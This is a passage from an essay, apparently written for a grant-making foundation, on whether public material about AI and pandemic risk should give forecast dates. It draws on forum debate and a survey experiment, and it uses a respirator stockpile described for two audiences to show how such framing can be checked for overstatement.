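Advocates who cite short timelines hope that a date will make officials act. In the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025), the commenter tlevin argued that evidence-based forecasts had already won attention from people in government who would otherwise have worked on something else. Dates also affect whom to persuade, because advocates need to reach the current US administration if the most important decisions will come before January 2029. Benjamin Todd added that most of the world hasn't heard the case for short timelines.

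Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. She thinks the risk is already high enough to act on, and that giving dates causes panic and leads people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. She has also seen people abandon promising projects because the full benefits might not arrive until 2029. Another commenter, David Manheim, thought the difference between five and seven years rarely changes which policies are needed.

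An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang suggests that early dates don't add much urgency. They surveyed 2,440 American adults, telling some that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060 and giving a control group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines did not generally increase concern or support for policies such as job retraining. Each of the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not increase support for policies to address it.

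In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss when each date was considered separately, perhaps because people found it more believable. People may react differently to forecasts about pandemics or war, and AI has advanced a great deal since the survey in March 2024. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that "by 2030" will win over a sceptical public.

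A predicted date can also pass without the prediction coming true. Someone who quotes their median forecast has, by their own estimate, a 50% chance of this happening. A trustee who thinks transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving within ten years should think a leaflet promising it by then is 75% likely to be wrong. Forecasters also keep changing their dates, as FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* shows.

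In the same discussion, Todd suggested talking about specific abilities and their effects instead. A warning about AI-assisted attacks can then sound urgent without a forecast. For example, Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, quotes an AI safety expert who fears "a 'Mythos' moment" for biology. The phrase refers to an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in most software, and it gives no year.

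The foundation should therefore leave dates out of most public material, especially for projects that would be useful under any timeline, but it must include them when the date is part of the case for the grant. If it asks a donor to pay now for talks on submarine tracking, it needs to tell the donor that its staff think transformative AI could arrive within ten years, how likely they think that is, and which forecasts they used.

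### One stockpile described in two ways

Suppose the foundation wants partners for a stockpile of 100,000 respirators, which would cost about $1.7 million at Snyder-Beattie's target price. It could tell a state health department:

> The grant will buy 100,000 reusable respirators for hospital, power and water workers. Each one filters out about 99% of particles and lasts 20 years in storage. Since 1918, a major pandemic has occurred about once every 27 years, and these respirators will help in the next one if the germ spreads through the air.

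It could tell a technology donor:

> The grant will buy 100,000 reusable respirators for hospital, power and water workers. AI may make it easier to create dangerous viruses, although laboratory trials have not yet shown that it clearly helps beginners. Each respirator filters out about 99% of particles, so it would help against a new airborne virus before anyone had identified it.

Both versions are accurate, and the foundation would buy the same equipment under either. The staff could check for overstatement by showing each version to a few people who know nothing about the grant, then asking them how much of the danger comes from AI and when they expect it. The staff would compare the answers with their own estimates.

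In the earlier example, AI accounted for 57% of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, but only about 9% once natural pandemics were included. If the donor's version leads readers to think that AI would cause nine-tenths of the pandemics in which these respirators might be used, the staff should add a sentence about influenza. A sentence like "These respirators will stop the AI-made pandemic expected by 2030" would mislead readers because it presents a possibility as a prediction, gives a date that the staff can't support and promises complete protection.

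The check can also catch a description that hides too much. If the foundation would fund a project only because of AI, readers should be able to tell. The respirators are worth buying without AI, so the health department's version can leave AI out. The foundation should still publish both versions on the same web page, because an official who came across the donor's version might wonder what else the foundation had left out.
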